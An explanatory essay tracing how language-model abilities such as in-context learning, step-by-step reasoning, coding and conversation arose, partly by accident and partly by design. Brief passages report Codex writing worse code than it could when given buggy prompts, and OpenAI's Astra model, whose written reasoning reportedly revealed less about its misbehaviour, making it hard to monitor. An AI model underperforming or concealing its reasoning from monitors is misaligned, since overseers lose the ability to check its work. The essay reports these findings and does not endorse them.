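Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made the narrower claim a year earlier that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". This was also wrong. Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, found 43,046 such pairs in PaLM's training data.

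After the criticism, a Google spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali, but had not trained it to translate. This accurately describes what Google intended, but leaves out that the training data contained tens of thousands of translation examples. Translation was also not unexpected by then, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 could already do it.

PaLM could translate Bengali, though nobody showed that it could translate "all of Bengali", a phrase that the linguist Emily Bender called unsubstantiated. In tests by Briakou and colleagues, the full model averaged 30.9 BLEU when translating into English from the 29 languages with the least training text, including Bengali. The version with 8 billion parameters, which had also trained on far less text, averaged 2.6. PaLM's training data had about 150 times as many translated pairs for French as for Bengali.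 PaLM probably made up for some of this shortage by applying what it had learned from translating other languages, as Google's 2016 model did with Portuguese and Spanish.

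## In-context learning and step-by-step reasoning, 2020 to 2026

GPT-2 could sometimes pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, but it rarely did the task well. Its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many, and on some tests it matched systems trained specifically for the task on thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this skill in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model's weights don't change, so anything it learns about the task has to come from the prompt, or context.

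### Examples in the prompt

OpenAI tested GPT-3 in three ways. In the zero-shot condition the prompt contained only an instruction, in the one-shot condition it also contained one solved example, and in the few-shot condition it contained as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. ("Zero-shot" here refers to the prompt. In Google's translation work it meant that a language pair was missing from the training data.)

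In one test, the researchers put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, and GPT-3 had to recover the word. A short few-shot prompt for this could be:

```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
b.r/e!a d = bread
c!a.n/d l.e =
```

A model that has picked up the pattern will continue with "candle". Examples helped a great deal on this test, and less on others:

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
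|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inserted characters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Reading words spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

For comparison, college applicants averaged 57% on the analogies.

Larger models gained more from examples. Across 42 benchmarks, average scores rose steadily with model size when models had no examples, and rose faster when they had many. On the analogies, GPT-3 gained significantly from examples, but the smaller models did not. In arithmetic, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition when it had examples, while a version with 13 billion parameters solved only about half. Memorised sums can't explain much of this, because Brown and colleagues searched the training data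 for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17.

The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, described this as surprising behaviour that GPT-2 had mostly lacked. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI were less surprised. They noted that language models had improved smoothly at predicting text as they grew, and thought in-context learning might improve just as strongly. They presented GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis.

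Other researchers had been building networks to learn from examples for years. In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained a network on many different mathematical functions until it could fit a new one from a series of examples, with its weights frozen. Every training sequence in that experiment gave the network practice at learning from examples, whereas GPT-3 trained on ordinary text, mostly web pages and books.

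In-context learning in GPT-3 was therefore partly targeted, because OpenAI chose the model's size in part to see whether the skill would improve. OpenAI is not known to have chosen any of the training text for that purpose. The skill was also partly foreseen, and OpenAI measured it before giving outsiders access to the model.

### Learning a task or recognising it

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, disputed the word "learners" in the title of OpenAI's paper. They argued that the examples in a prompt mainly indicate which of its existing skills the model should use. In their view, a few sentences paired with translations cannot teach anyone French, so a model that translates after reading them must already have known how.

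They tested this on French-to-English translation with a version of GPT-3 that they took to have 13 billion parameters. OpenAI's zero-shot prompt scored 18.7 BLEU, and adding ten examples raised this to 27.9. In many of the failures with OpenAI's prompt, the model had continued in French or printed blanks instead of translating. A prompt with no examples that labelled the two sentences "French:" and "English:" scored 33.3. Adding one example to that prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as the start of a story. This was a single task, though, and OpenAI had reported 38.3 for a model of that size with 64 examples, so examples could still help.

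Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) gave the idea a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. To predict a page well, a model has to infer what sort of page it is, since recipes continue differently from court judgments. A prompt full of examples poses the same problem, with tasks in place of kinds of page:

p(next text | prompt) = Σ p(next text | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt), summed over possible tasks

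Each example changes the second factor. Suppose a model gives "double the number" a starting probability of 0.5, "add two" 0.4 and "square it" 0.1. Suppose also that text following a rule gives the right answer with probability 0.9, and any particular wrong answer with probability 0.01. (These numbers are invented.) The example "2 → 4" fits all three rules and changes nothing. The example "3 → 9" fits only squaring, whose probability becomes:

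(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 0.09 ÷ 0.099 ≈ 0.91

After "5 → 25" it is above 0.99. The model has used these examples only to identify squaring as the task, not to learn how to square numbers.

Xie and colleagues trained small networks to predict artificial documents, each generated from one of several hidden sets of rules. The networks did better on prompts with more and longer examples, even though no training document looked like a list of examples. When every training document followed the same rules, so that there was nothing to infer, in-context learning failed. It also failed for sets of rules absent from training, as expected if the networks were recognising tasks rather than learning them.

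Experiments on real models support both views. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in example questions with random ones, and the accuracy of 12 models, including GPT-3, barely fell. The models were evidently using the examples for their topic and format rather than their answers. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that favourable film reviews, for instance, were marked negative. Small models kept using the labels in their normal sense, but the largest ones followed the examples. GPT-3's results on the character-removal test are also hard to explain as pure recognition. It could seldom do the task without examples, and Brown and colleagues thought such puzzles were unlikely to be in the training data, although they could not confirm it.

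### Induction heads

A probabilistic description doesn't explain how a network carries out the inference. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, proposes the best-known mechanism. A transformer contains many attention heads, small components that each take information from particular earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

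This takes two heads in successive layers. Suppose the text so far is "Dr Quill sat down. Dr":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Dr | Quill | sat | down | . | Dr |
| Added by the first head: the token before | none | Dr | Quill | sat | down | . |

The first head records at each position the token before it. At position 6, where the token is "Dr", the second head, called the induction head, finds that the record at position 2 is also "Dr" and raises the probability of the token there, "Quill". This procedure does not require "Dr Quill" to have appeared in the training data. If a head also accepts similar tokens as matches, it can continue a list of examples by finding an earlier item like the current one and producing something like what followed it.

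Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage grew sharply during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads together, showed no such growth until the researchers changed the design so that one layer could do both steps. Removing the induction heads from small trained models eliminated most of the advantage.

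For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only the coincidence in timing as evidence, and predicting the 500th token well is a much broader skill than learning a task from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the narrower skill by comparing induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so copying may be a step toward a more abstract mechanism.

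### The kind of text that teaches it

A network will develop such heads only if they help it predict its training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind looked for the features of data that make these heads useful. They trained transformers to label the last handwritten character in a sequence, with each earlier character followed by its label. Some sequences were "bursty", meaning the same few characters came up several times. Natural text is bursty too. For example, a rare surname may appear ten times on one page.

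The researchers then tested the networks on characters they had never seen, with labels assigned only within the sequence. Networks did better when trained on more bursty sequences and on a larger number of different characters, most of them rare. A network can store a common character's label in its weights if the label never changes, but when there are too many labels to store, looking back through the sequence works better. Older recurrent networks did not learn to do this even from the same data, so the transformer's design also mattered.

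In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2024) studied real text rather than handwriting. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as two lines of a table or two sentences that each give a country's capital. The researchers detected these pairs by checking whether training a model on one phrase made it better at predicting the other. Removing parallel structures from the training text cut the models' accuracy at in-context learning by 51%, whereas removing the same amount of text at random cut it by 2%. The drop remained when they excluded simple repetition, so copying exact phrases does not fully explain the effect.

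OpenAI did not have to look for text with these features, because almost any large collection of web pages contains plenty of it.

### The part played by chance

Models with the same design, trained on the same text, do not always develop the same skills. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how much a network's random starting weights matter. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved at 154 points during training, and examined ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

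One test gave the model a repeated series of digits, and it had to continue the second copy as an induction head would. At 160 million parameters and above, all ten models learned to do this. At smaller sizes some never did, although they differed from the successful models of the same size only in their random starting weights. The successful runs learned the skill at different points in training, earlier on average in larger models. Within a single run, the probability of the right answer jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next.

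To find out what had changed, the researchers copied the attention patterns of individual heads from the version of the model just after the jump into the version just before it. With the patterns of 16 heads replaced, the earlier version could do most of what the later one did. The two heads that mattered for the digits were a previous-token head and a copying head, the same pair as in the Dr Quill example, and the model needed both.

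Baherwani and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement to how hard it is to find a pattern that depends on only a few earlier tokens. They reproduced it in an artificial task where each output depended on three of 16 inputs. In ordinary training, the network went through long periods without progress, each followed by a sharp improvement. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right inputs, the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

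The study tracked only one prompt per skill, and its largest model was about 400 times smaller than GPT-3. Its larger models were also more reliable. Chance may therefore matter little for simple copying in a modern model, but a skill at the limit of what a model can learn may appear in one training run and not in the next, even if the training plan is the same.

### Step-by-step reasoning in a text adventure

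OpenAI knew about in-context learning before it released GPT-3, but it does not seem to have known that the model could solve harder problems by writing out the steps. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, early users discovered this in July 2020, about two months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Some of them were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story. Its paid "Dragon" version ran on GPT-3.

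OpenAI had found that GPT-3 got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right even with examples. Players found that it did better if they wrote a scene in which a character works through the problem aloud. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid posted several such dialogues, including one in which the character tries out possible answers one after another. The Atlantic later ran the headline "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning", an article listed in Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*. (4chan is an anonymous message board.)

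The early evidence was anecdotal. *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (Robertson, 2020) describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. When asked for a method, the model proposed two steps, explained the first wrongly, and recovered after another prompt. Robertson then ran two sessions, one to pick out the next number and the other to keep the running total, but the model still struggled with large sums. One commenter warned that people would share the cases that best hid how much of the work the human was doing. Another pasted in Robertson's opening question and got nothing useful.

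In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell prompted GPT-3 to work in steps without a human taking part in the dialogue. They added a general sentence, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", after the question and let GPT-3 continue. In one published example, GPT-3 had to find f(f(3)), where f(x) is x times x. It wrote out steps but answered 27 instead of 81. They gave no accuracy figures for the method.

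In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google supplied the figures in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which gave the technique its usual name. They wrote eight sample problems with the working shown and put them before each new question. In May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the samples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" to the question, had the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer.

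| Model and test | Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, school maths problems (GSM8K) | Eight examples, without and then with working | 18% | 57% |
| text-davinci-002, the same problems | "Let's think step by step" | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| text-davinci-002, simpler arithmetic problems (MultiArith) | "Let's think step by step" | 17.7% | 78.7% |

PaLM's 57% was slightly above the previous record of 55%, set by a GPT-3-based system fine-tuned for these problems. Wei and colleagues found that written reasoning helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models produced fluent but illogical reasoning. The text-davinci-002 results are weaker evidence that the skill emerged without training for it, because OpenAI had already fine-tuned that model to follow instructions.

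### Why writing out the steps helps

A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. Reynolds and McDonell noted that if the first token of a model's reply has to be the answer, the model must solve the whole problem in one pass through the network. If it answers 37 × 24 immediately, it has to do all the multiplying and carrying in that pass. If it first writes 37 × 20 = 740, then 37 × 4 = 148, then 740 + 148 = 888, each pass handles one easy piece, and the text holds the intermediate results.

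Errors still compound when a model reasons step by step. If it gets each step right with probability P, and every step has to be right, it solves an n-step problem with probability Pⁿ. Gwern calculates that over five steps, 90% accuracy per step gives about 59% overall, and 99% gives about 95%. Small models make too many mistakes per step to gain much. In larger models, a modest improvement per step can turn a method that usually fails into one that usually works, which may be why the benefit seemed to appear so suddenly as models grew.

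People rarely show their working in the text that models train on, so a base model imitating that text tends to give the answer straight away. Gwern suggests that this is why GPT-3 did not reason in writing until someone prompted it to. GPT-3 already had the skill when OpenAI released it, but the standard tests did not elicit it.

How long it took to discover step-by-step reasoning depends on whose discovery one counts. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months from OpenAI's paper to the one by Wei and colleagues, and concludes that developers may not be able to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release. But people playing a game with the model took only a few weeks to discover it. Gwern treats the academic papers as rediscoveries, though the researchers may not have got the idea from the game. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* traces it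 to work from 2017 on training models to explain their answers, and by 2021 other teams were training models on worked solutions and on "scratchpads" of intermediate results.

As far as is known, nobody chose any of GPT-3's training data to make it reason in steps, and outside users were the first to report that it could. People already knew that a model could learn to write out solutions by training on thousands of them. But according to Gwern, nobody predicted that a general text model would do so on request. Step-by-step reasoning was closer to a strict accident than chess, translation or in-context learning.

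### From by-product to target

Step-by-step reasoning began as an accident, but by 2023 developers routinely trained models on written reasoning, Gwern reports. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls these reasoning models "specially trained cousins" of ordinary language models. In May 2026 one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

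OpenAI published little about its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a good deal about its own in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. To make an experimental model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had kept to that format, not on the content of the reasoning.

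For each question the model wrote a group of answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes everything in the right answer more likely and everything in the wrong ones less likely, including whatever reasoning led up to each answer.

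During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek reported that the model had begun to review its own work and try other approaches, which no one had programmed it to do. In a famous example, it stops partway through an algebra problem, writes "Wait, wait", and refers to an "aha moment" before starting again.

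*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this claim by sampling answers from DeepSeek's base model before any reinforcement learning. The model already rechecked its work and used phrases like "aha", but answers with such self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Some of the growth in answer length came from a flaw in the training formula, which penalised long wrong answers less per token than short ones. DeepSeek later acknowledged that web pages in the base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned to recheck its work from other AI systems.

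R1-Zero's accuracy rose greatly, which Liu and colleagues do not dispute. Their evidence suggests that rechecking did not first appear during reinforcement learning, and it is part of a wider debate over whether such training creates skills or brings out existing ones. Either way, DeepSeek intended R1-Zero to reason, since it asked for reasoning in the prompt and rewarded the results. No one specified rechecking, just as no one specified TD-Gammon's backgammon openings, but training may strengthen such tactics wherever they help to earn the reward.

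### Reasoning without writing

Models can also do some reasoning that never appears in their output. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model must get from the description to "spider" and from there to eight, and it can do both inside the network before it produces a word. Woodruff and colleagues estimated in 2026 that the best models could solve problems about three minutes long in this way half the time, according to Gwern's directory. (Such estimates usually measure length by how long a person would take.)

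In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Developers target reasoning most directly through reinforcement learning on long written solutions, but unwritten reasoning seems to depend mainly on pretraining, when the model only predicts text. That would make it a by-product of better pretraining, much as in-context learning was. It also means that written steps matter less for any given problem as models improve, so a later model may do in one step a sum that GPT-3 had to spread over five lines.

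Developers may now be designing for unwritten reasoning as well. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's new Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth. A network with recurrent depth passes its internal results through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more work without writing anything down. In OpenAI's own tests, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. If TechCrunch's report is right, Astra's unwritten reasoning is at least partly intended, though outsiders cannot tell how much comes from the design and how much from better pretraining.

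## Coding and conversation, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 could also write computer programs. In *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, Matuschak (2023) quotes a news story about a talk by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research when it built GPT-3. Amodei said staff noticed during training that the model could program in Python, and learned from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript.

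### Programs from a text predictor

OpenAI did not try to teach GPT-3 to program. "We just scraped the web", Amodei recalls in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), and somewhere between 0.1% and 1% of the resulting text was Python. The programs GPT-3 wrote were very simple, and it could have memorised many of them. But it could also write code for new situations that did not exist anywhere on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. This surprised Amodei because the conventional wisdom was that language models could not reason at all.

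In July 2020 OpenAI began giving selected outsiders access to GPT-3. It wanted them to help explore what the model could do, according to *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*. One early user, Jordan Singer, a designer at the payments company Square, gave GPT-3 a few plain descriptions of smartphone apps, each with the code that would produce the app in a design tool called Figma. The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) reported that GPT-3 could then write such code for new descriptions, and that Singer typically had to change only a detail or two. This was in-context learning with a kind of text that few people had thought to try.

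GPT-3's programming fits the definition of a strict accident. There is no record that its makers chose data or rewards to teach it programming, or that anyone predicted it would program. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist who helped compile a list of dozens of abilities that appear only in larger models, told Quanta Magazine that such things were "never discussed in any literature that I'm aware of" (*The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models*, 2023). Researchers had already trained transformers specifically on code, but that is different from expecting a general text model to program. Before release, GPT-3's makers knew about Python but not about the websites.

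### Grading a program by running it

A year later, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described GPT-3's programming as rudimentary, but exciting because OpenAI had not explicitly trained the model to write code. They introduced the HumanEval benchmark and Codex, a set of models that OpenAI did train to write code.

HumanEval has 164 problems. Each gives the first line of a Python function and an English description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub held solutions to many published exercises, and the models had trained on much of GitHub.

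A computer grades each program by running it on several inputs, and a single wrong result means failure. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Python counts positions from 0, so in the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the numbers in even positions are 5 and 7, and the answer is 12. A program that added every odd number would return 13 and fail. Codex solved this problem in about 17% of attempts.

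Running the program matters because there are many ways to write the same function. Chen and colleagues also tried BLEU, the overlap score that translation researchers use, and found that incorrect programs often scored higher than working ones.

Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, the researchers generated 200 programs per problem and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts would pass. If c of n programs pass, then:

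pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only failures. Suppose two of five programs pass and the user gets two attempts. Three of the ten possible pairs contain no working program, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%.

These are the scores with one attempt:

| Model | Code in its training data | Problems solved |
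|---|---|---|
| GPT, 12 billion parameters | Whatever the general text contained | 0% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | A general dataset with 8% code from GitHub | 11.6% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub | 28.8% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion parameters | The same, plus standalone functions known to work | 37.7% |

With 100 attempts, Codex-S solved 77.5%.

The zero in the table counts against the claim that GPT-3 could program. Chen and colleagues report it as GPT-3's score, but the model they tested had about a fifteenth as many parameters as the GPT-3 that impressed early users, and the full model may have done a little better. HumanEval's problems are also harder than the programs people were showing one another in 2020, and some are comparable to simple interview questions for software jobs. Still, GPT-3's coding barely counted as a capability, because it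 was reliable enough to show that the model had some ability but not to save a programmer much work.

### The turn to code

OpenAI acted on the discovery quickly. It collected the Python files for Codex in May 2020, the month it published the GPT-3 paper and about two months before it let outsiders use the model. Amodei's reasoning, as told to Midha, was that if a model did this well with so little code and effort, adding far more code was bound to work.

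The accidental coding skill inspired Codex but contributed little else to it. Chen and colleagues expected a model already trained on English to learn programming better, so they started from GPT models and trained them further on 100 billion tokens of code. To their surprise, this gave no better results than starting from random weights, though training went faster. They suggest the code dataset was so large that the earlier training made no difference to the results.

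To train Codex-S, OpenAI researchers collected about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview sites, and about 40,000 functions from working software. They had Codex attempt each problem 100 times, checked its answers with the same kind of test used to grade the models, and dropped the problems it never solved, which were either ambiguous or too hard. A version of Codex later powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type.

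Training Codex to write code also produced a behavior its makers did not want. When the code in a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt told it to write correct code. The gap was larger in larger models. A model trained to predict code will continue buggy code with more buggy code, because that is what usually follows in the training data.

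Other developers followed, and Meta increased the share of code in its pretraining data from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025). Some earlier models, including PaLM, were also trained on code, although their developers did not explicitly intend them for programming.

### Whether code improves reasoning

One reason to include code in a model that will never need to program is that it may help with other things. The later lines of a program depend on exactly what the earlier lines did. To predict what this program prints, a model has to keep track of a changing value:

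```
x = 3
x = x + 2
print(x)
```

That sort of bookkeeping also helps in following a story or an argument. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), researchers replaced part of the ordinary text in a training set with Python. With up to 50% Python, the models did as well as before on language tasks and far better on bAbI, which tests the ability to track people and objects in short stories. *Dolma* (2024) reports that a model trained without code failed every bAbI task, while models trained with some code improved. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a model trained partly on code beat one of the same size trained only on text on most reasoning tests, few of which involved programming.

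Aryabumi and colleagues ran the most systematic of these experiments, training 64 models. One comparison was between two models trained on 400 billion tokens each. The model trained on code for the first half and mostly text for the second scored 8.8% higher on reasoning tests in ordinary English than the model trained only on text. (Score differences here are relative, so a score of 50 would become about 54.) It scored about 14% lower on general knowledge, by their figures. In other experiments, which kept the mixture of code and text fixed throughout training, 25% code was best for reasoning and raised scores by 3.4%. A model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than one trained without code.

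Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, dispute the usual conclusion. They sorted a corpus of 10 trillion tokens more finely than earlier researchers had, separating pure code from pages that mix code with explanations. They then replaced only the pure code with more of the other data. The model trained with pure code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics, on average, than the model trained without it. It scored 22.64% lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, but almost the same on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems.

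Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies credited code with effects that came from a mixture of code and other text. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, counted formats such as HTML and Markdown as code, although these mostly contain ordinary writing. To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise code by its structure, then used it to pick out mathematical texts laid out in a similar way, with explicit steps and sub-goals. Giving these texts a larger share of the mathematics data raised average mathematics scores by 17.56%.

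The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments replaced code with different data. Aryabumi and colleagues used general text. Zhao and colleagues used a mix that included extra mathematics and extra explained code, which should help with mathematics. Models may well learn more reasoning from code than from an average web page, but less than from a worked solution.

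In either case, better reasoning was at first a by-product of adding code. If a developer now chooses the share of code to improve reasoning, the improvement is intended.

### Conversation before ChatGPT

Conversation is a less clear case, because people had been building programs for it since the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and applied rules that were written in advance rather than learned from data, so "I am unhappy" might produce "How long have you been unhappy?"

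Weizenbaum intended ELIZA to hold a conversation of sorts, but not to make people feel understood. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalls being startled at how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program. A secretary who had watched him build it asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. The attachment was unintended, but it came mostly from the users, so it is hard to call it a capability of a program that only rearranged sentences.

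Google deliberately built models for conversation. It announced the first, Meena, in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3, and had trained it on conversations from public social media. Google's researchers had people judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what had come before. They included specificity because a vague reply such as "I don't know" nearly always makes sense. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots. For Meena's successor, LaMDA, the researchers added measures of interestingness, safety and "groundedness", meaning whether outside sources supported the reply's factual claims. They then fine-tuned the model using people's ratings on these measures. LaMDA still provoked a reaction that Google had not sought when one of the company's engineers, Blake Lemoine, publicly argued in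 June 2022 that the model was sentient. Google denied this.

GPT-3 was not trained specifically for conversation, yet it could hold one. As The New York Times described in 2020, a user who began the prompt with some dialogue got more dialogue back. Mckay Wrigley, a programmer, had GPT-3 answer questions in the style of the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman. Kaufman called one answer "crazy accurate" but was less impressed after chatting with the imitation at length. GPT-3's ability to converse was foreseeable, because Google had just published a chatbot that was also trained to predict text.

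### InstructGPT

GPT-3 was a base model, so users had to write prompts that the answer would naturally continue. OpenAI built models that follow instructions so that people could simply ask, according to *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, TwinMind's automated summary of an interview with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI released the best-known of these models, InstructGPT, in January 2022.

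OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. It then had people compare pairs of the model's answers, and trained a second model to give each answer a score, r, that would predict their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 88%. When people chose B instead, training adjusted the scores to make that choice more likely. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with the scores as the reward. Evaluators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many.

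OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, but the model did so more widely than its fine-tuning data would suggest. More than 96% of that data was in English, and very little of it concerned code. InstructGPT could still answer questions about programs, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although it often replied in English. Ouyang and colleagues called this generalisation promising in their paper on the model.

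The most likely explanation is that pretraining had already taught the model some French and some Python, and fine-tuning then taught it a general habit of doing what the prompt asks, whatever the language. Google's translation model had similarly translated between pairs of familiar languages that it had not been trained to pair. The developers chose to teach the habit, but the model also applied it in cases they had not listed, so they had only partly targeted the wider skill.

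### What was accidental about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its conversational manner was intended, but its popularity was accidental and its range of skills was partly so.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to converse. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Liam Fedus, one of its developers, says the team started from the same language model as InstructGPT, used a similar method and added conversational data, which "had a big positive impact". Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, says the team wanted the model, among other things, to ask a follow-up question when a request is unclear, to say that it is an AI system, and to refuse when it is not supposed to help.

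Some details of ChatGPT's behavior still came from the raters rather than the developers' plan. It often began its replies with "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Nobody had explicitly put that phrase in, but the raters ranked it highly, and training made it more common. The developers may also disagree about whether the refusals were intended. Leike includes them among the things ChatGPT had to do, while Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, says the model "just automatically learned" them from people's preferences.

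The breadth of ChatGPT's skills came mostly from pretraining. Schulman told Heaven that its raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of earlier models, and Leike said the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year. Many of those skills were by-products. For example, a DeepMind engineer got ChatGPT to imitate a Linux terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) and give the output of a program that finds the first ten prime numbers. Quanta Magazine noted that ChatGPT finished faster than a real machine. It was predicting what would appear on the screen rather than running the program, and the first ten primes are easy to predict.

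Programming, however, had become a planned feature by the time ChatGPT was released, even if new users were amazed that a chatbot could write Python. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models behind ChatGPT on a mixture of text and code, after two years of work on Codex.

The public response surprised OpenAI, which had presented ChatGPT as a "research preview". Agarwal called the number of users "definitely a surprise for all of us". Schulman had expected people to find it intuitive and for it to gain a following, but not for it to become so mainstream. Asked what was driving the enthusiasm, Leike said, "We don't know." Heaven reported that tens of millions of people had used it within about three months.

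Fedus told The Verge (2024) that about 10% of the early testers used ChatGPT every day, and that two company founders among them kept it open for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team only later saw this heavy use as a sign that the product might last. Fedus also knew at the time that many earlier attempts at a general chatbot had failed.

ChatGPT does not count as an unintended capability, because the surprise was how popular it became. The models OpenAI was already selling could do almost everything ChatGPT did, but most people had never tried them. The surprise shows that developers can know what a model can do and still misjudge what will happen when it becomes easy to use.

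### When there is a second version

Coding and conversation followed a similar path at OpenAI. People noticed that a general text model had some skill at each, researchers found a way to measure that skill, and the company then trained models to improve it. The steps overlapped, since OpenAI was collecting code for Codex a year before it published HumanEval. Google was training models for dialogue before anyone had chatted with GPT-3.

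OpenAI could train models with the same methods it used to evaluate them. It could choose training examples for Codex-S by automatically checking whether programs worked, and it could turn people's comparisons of a model's answers into a reward. Developers can train a skill once they can score it, which helps to explain why useful by-products soon become deliberate training targets.

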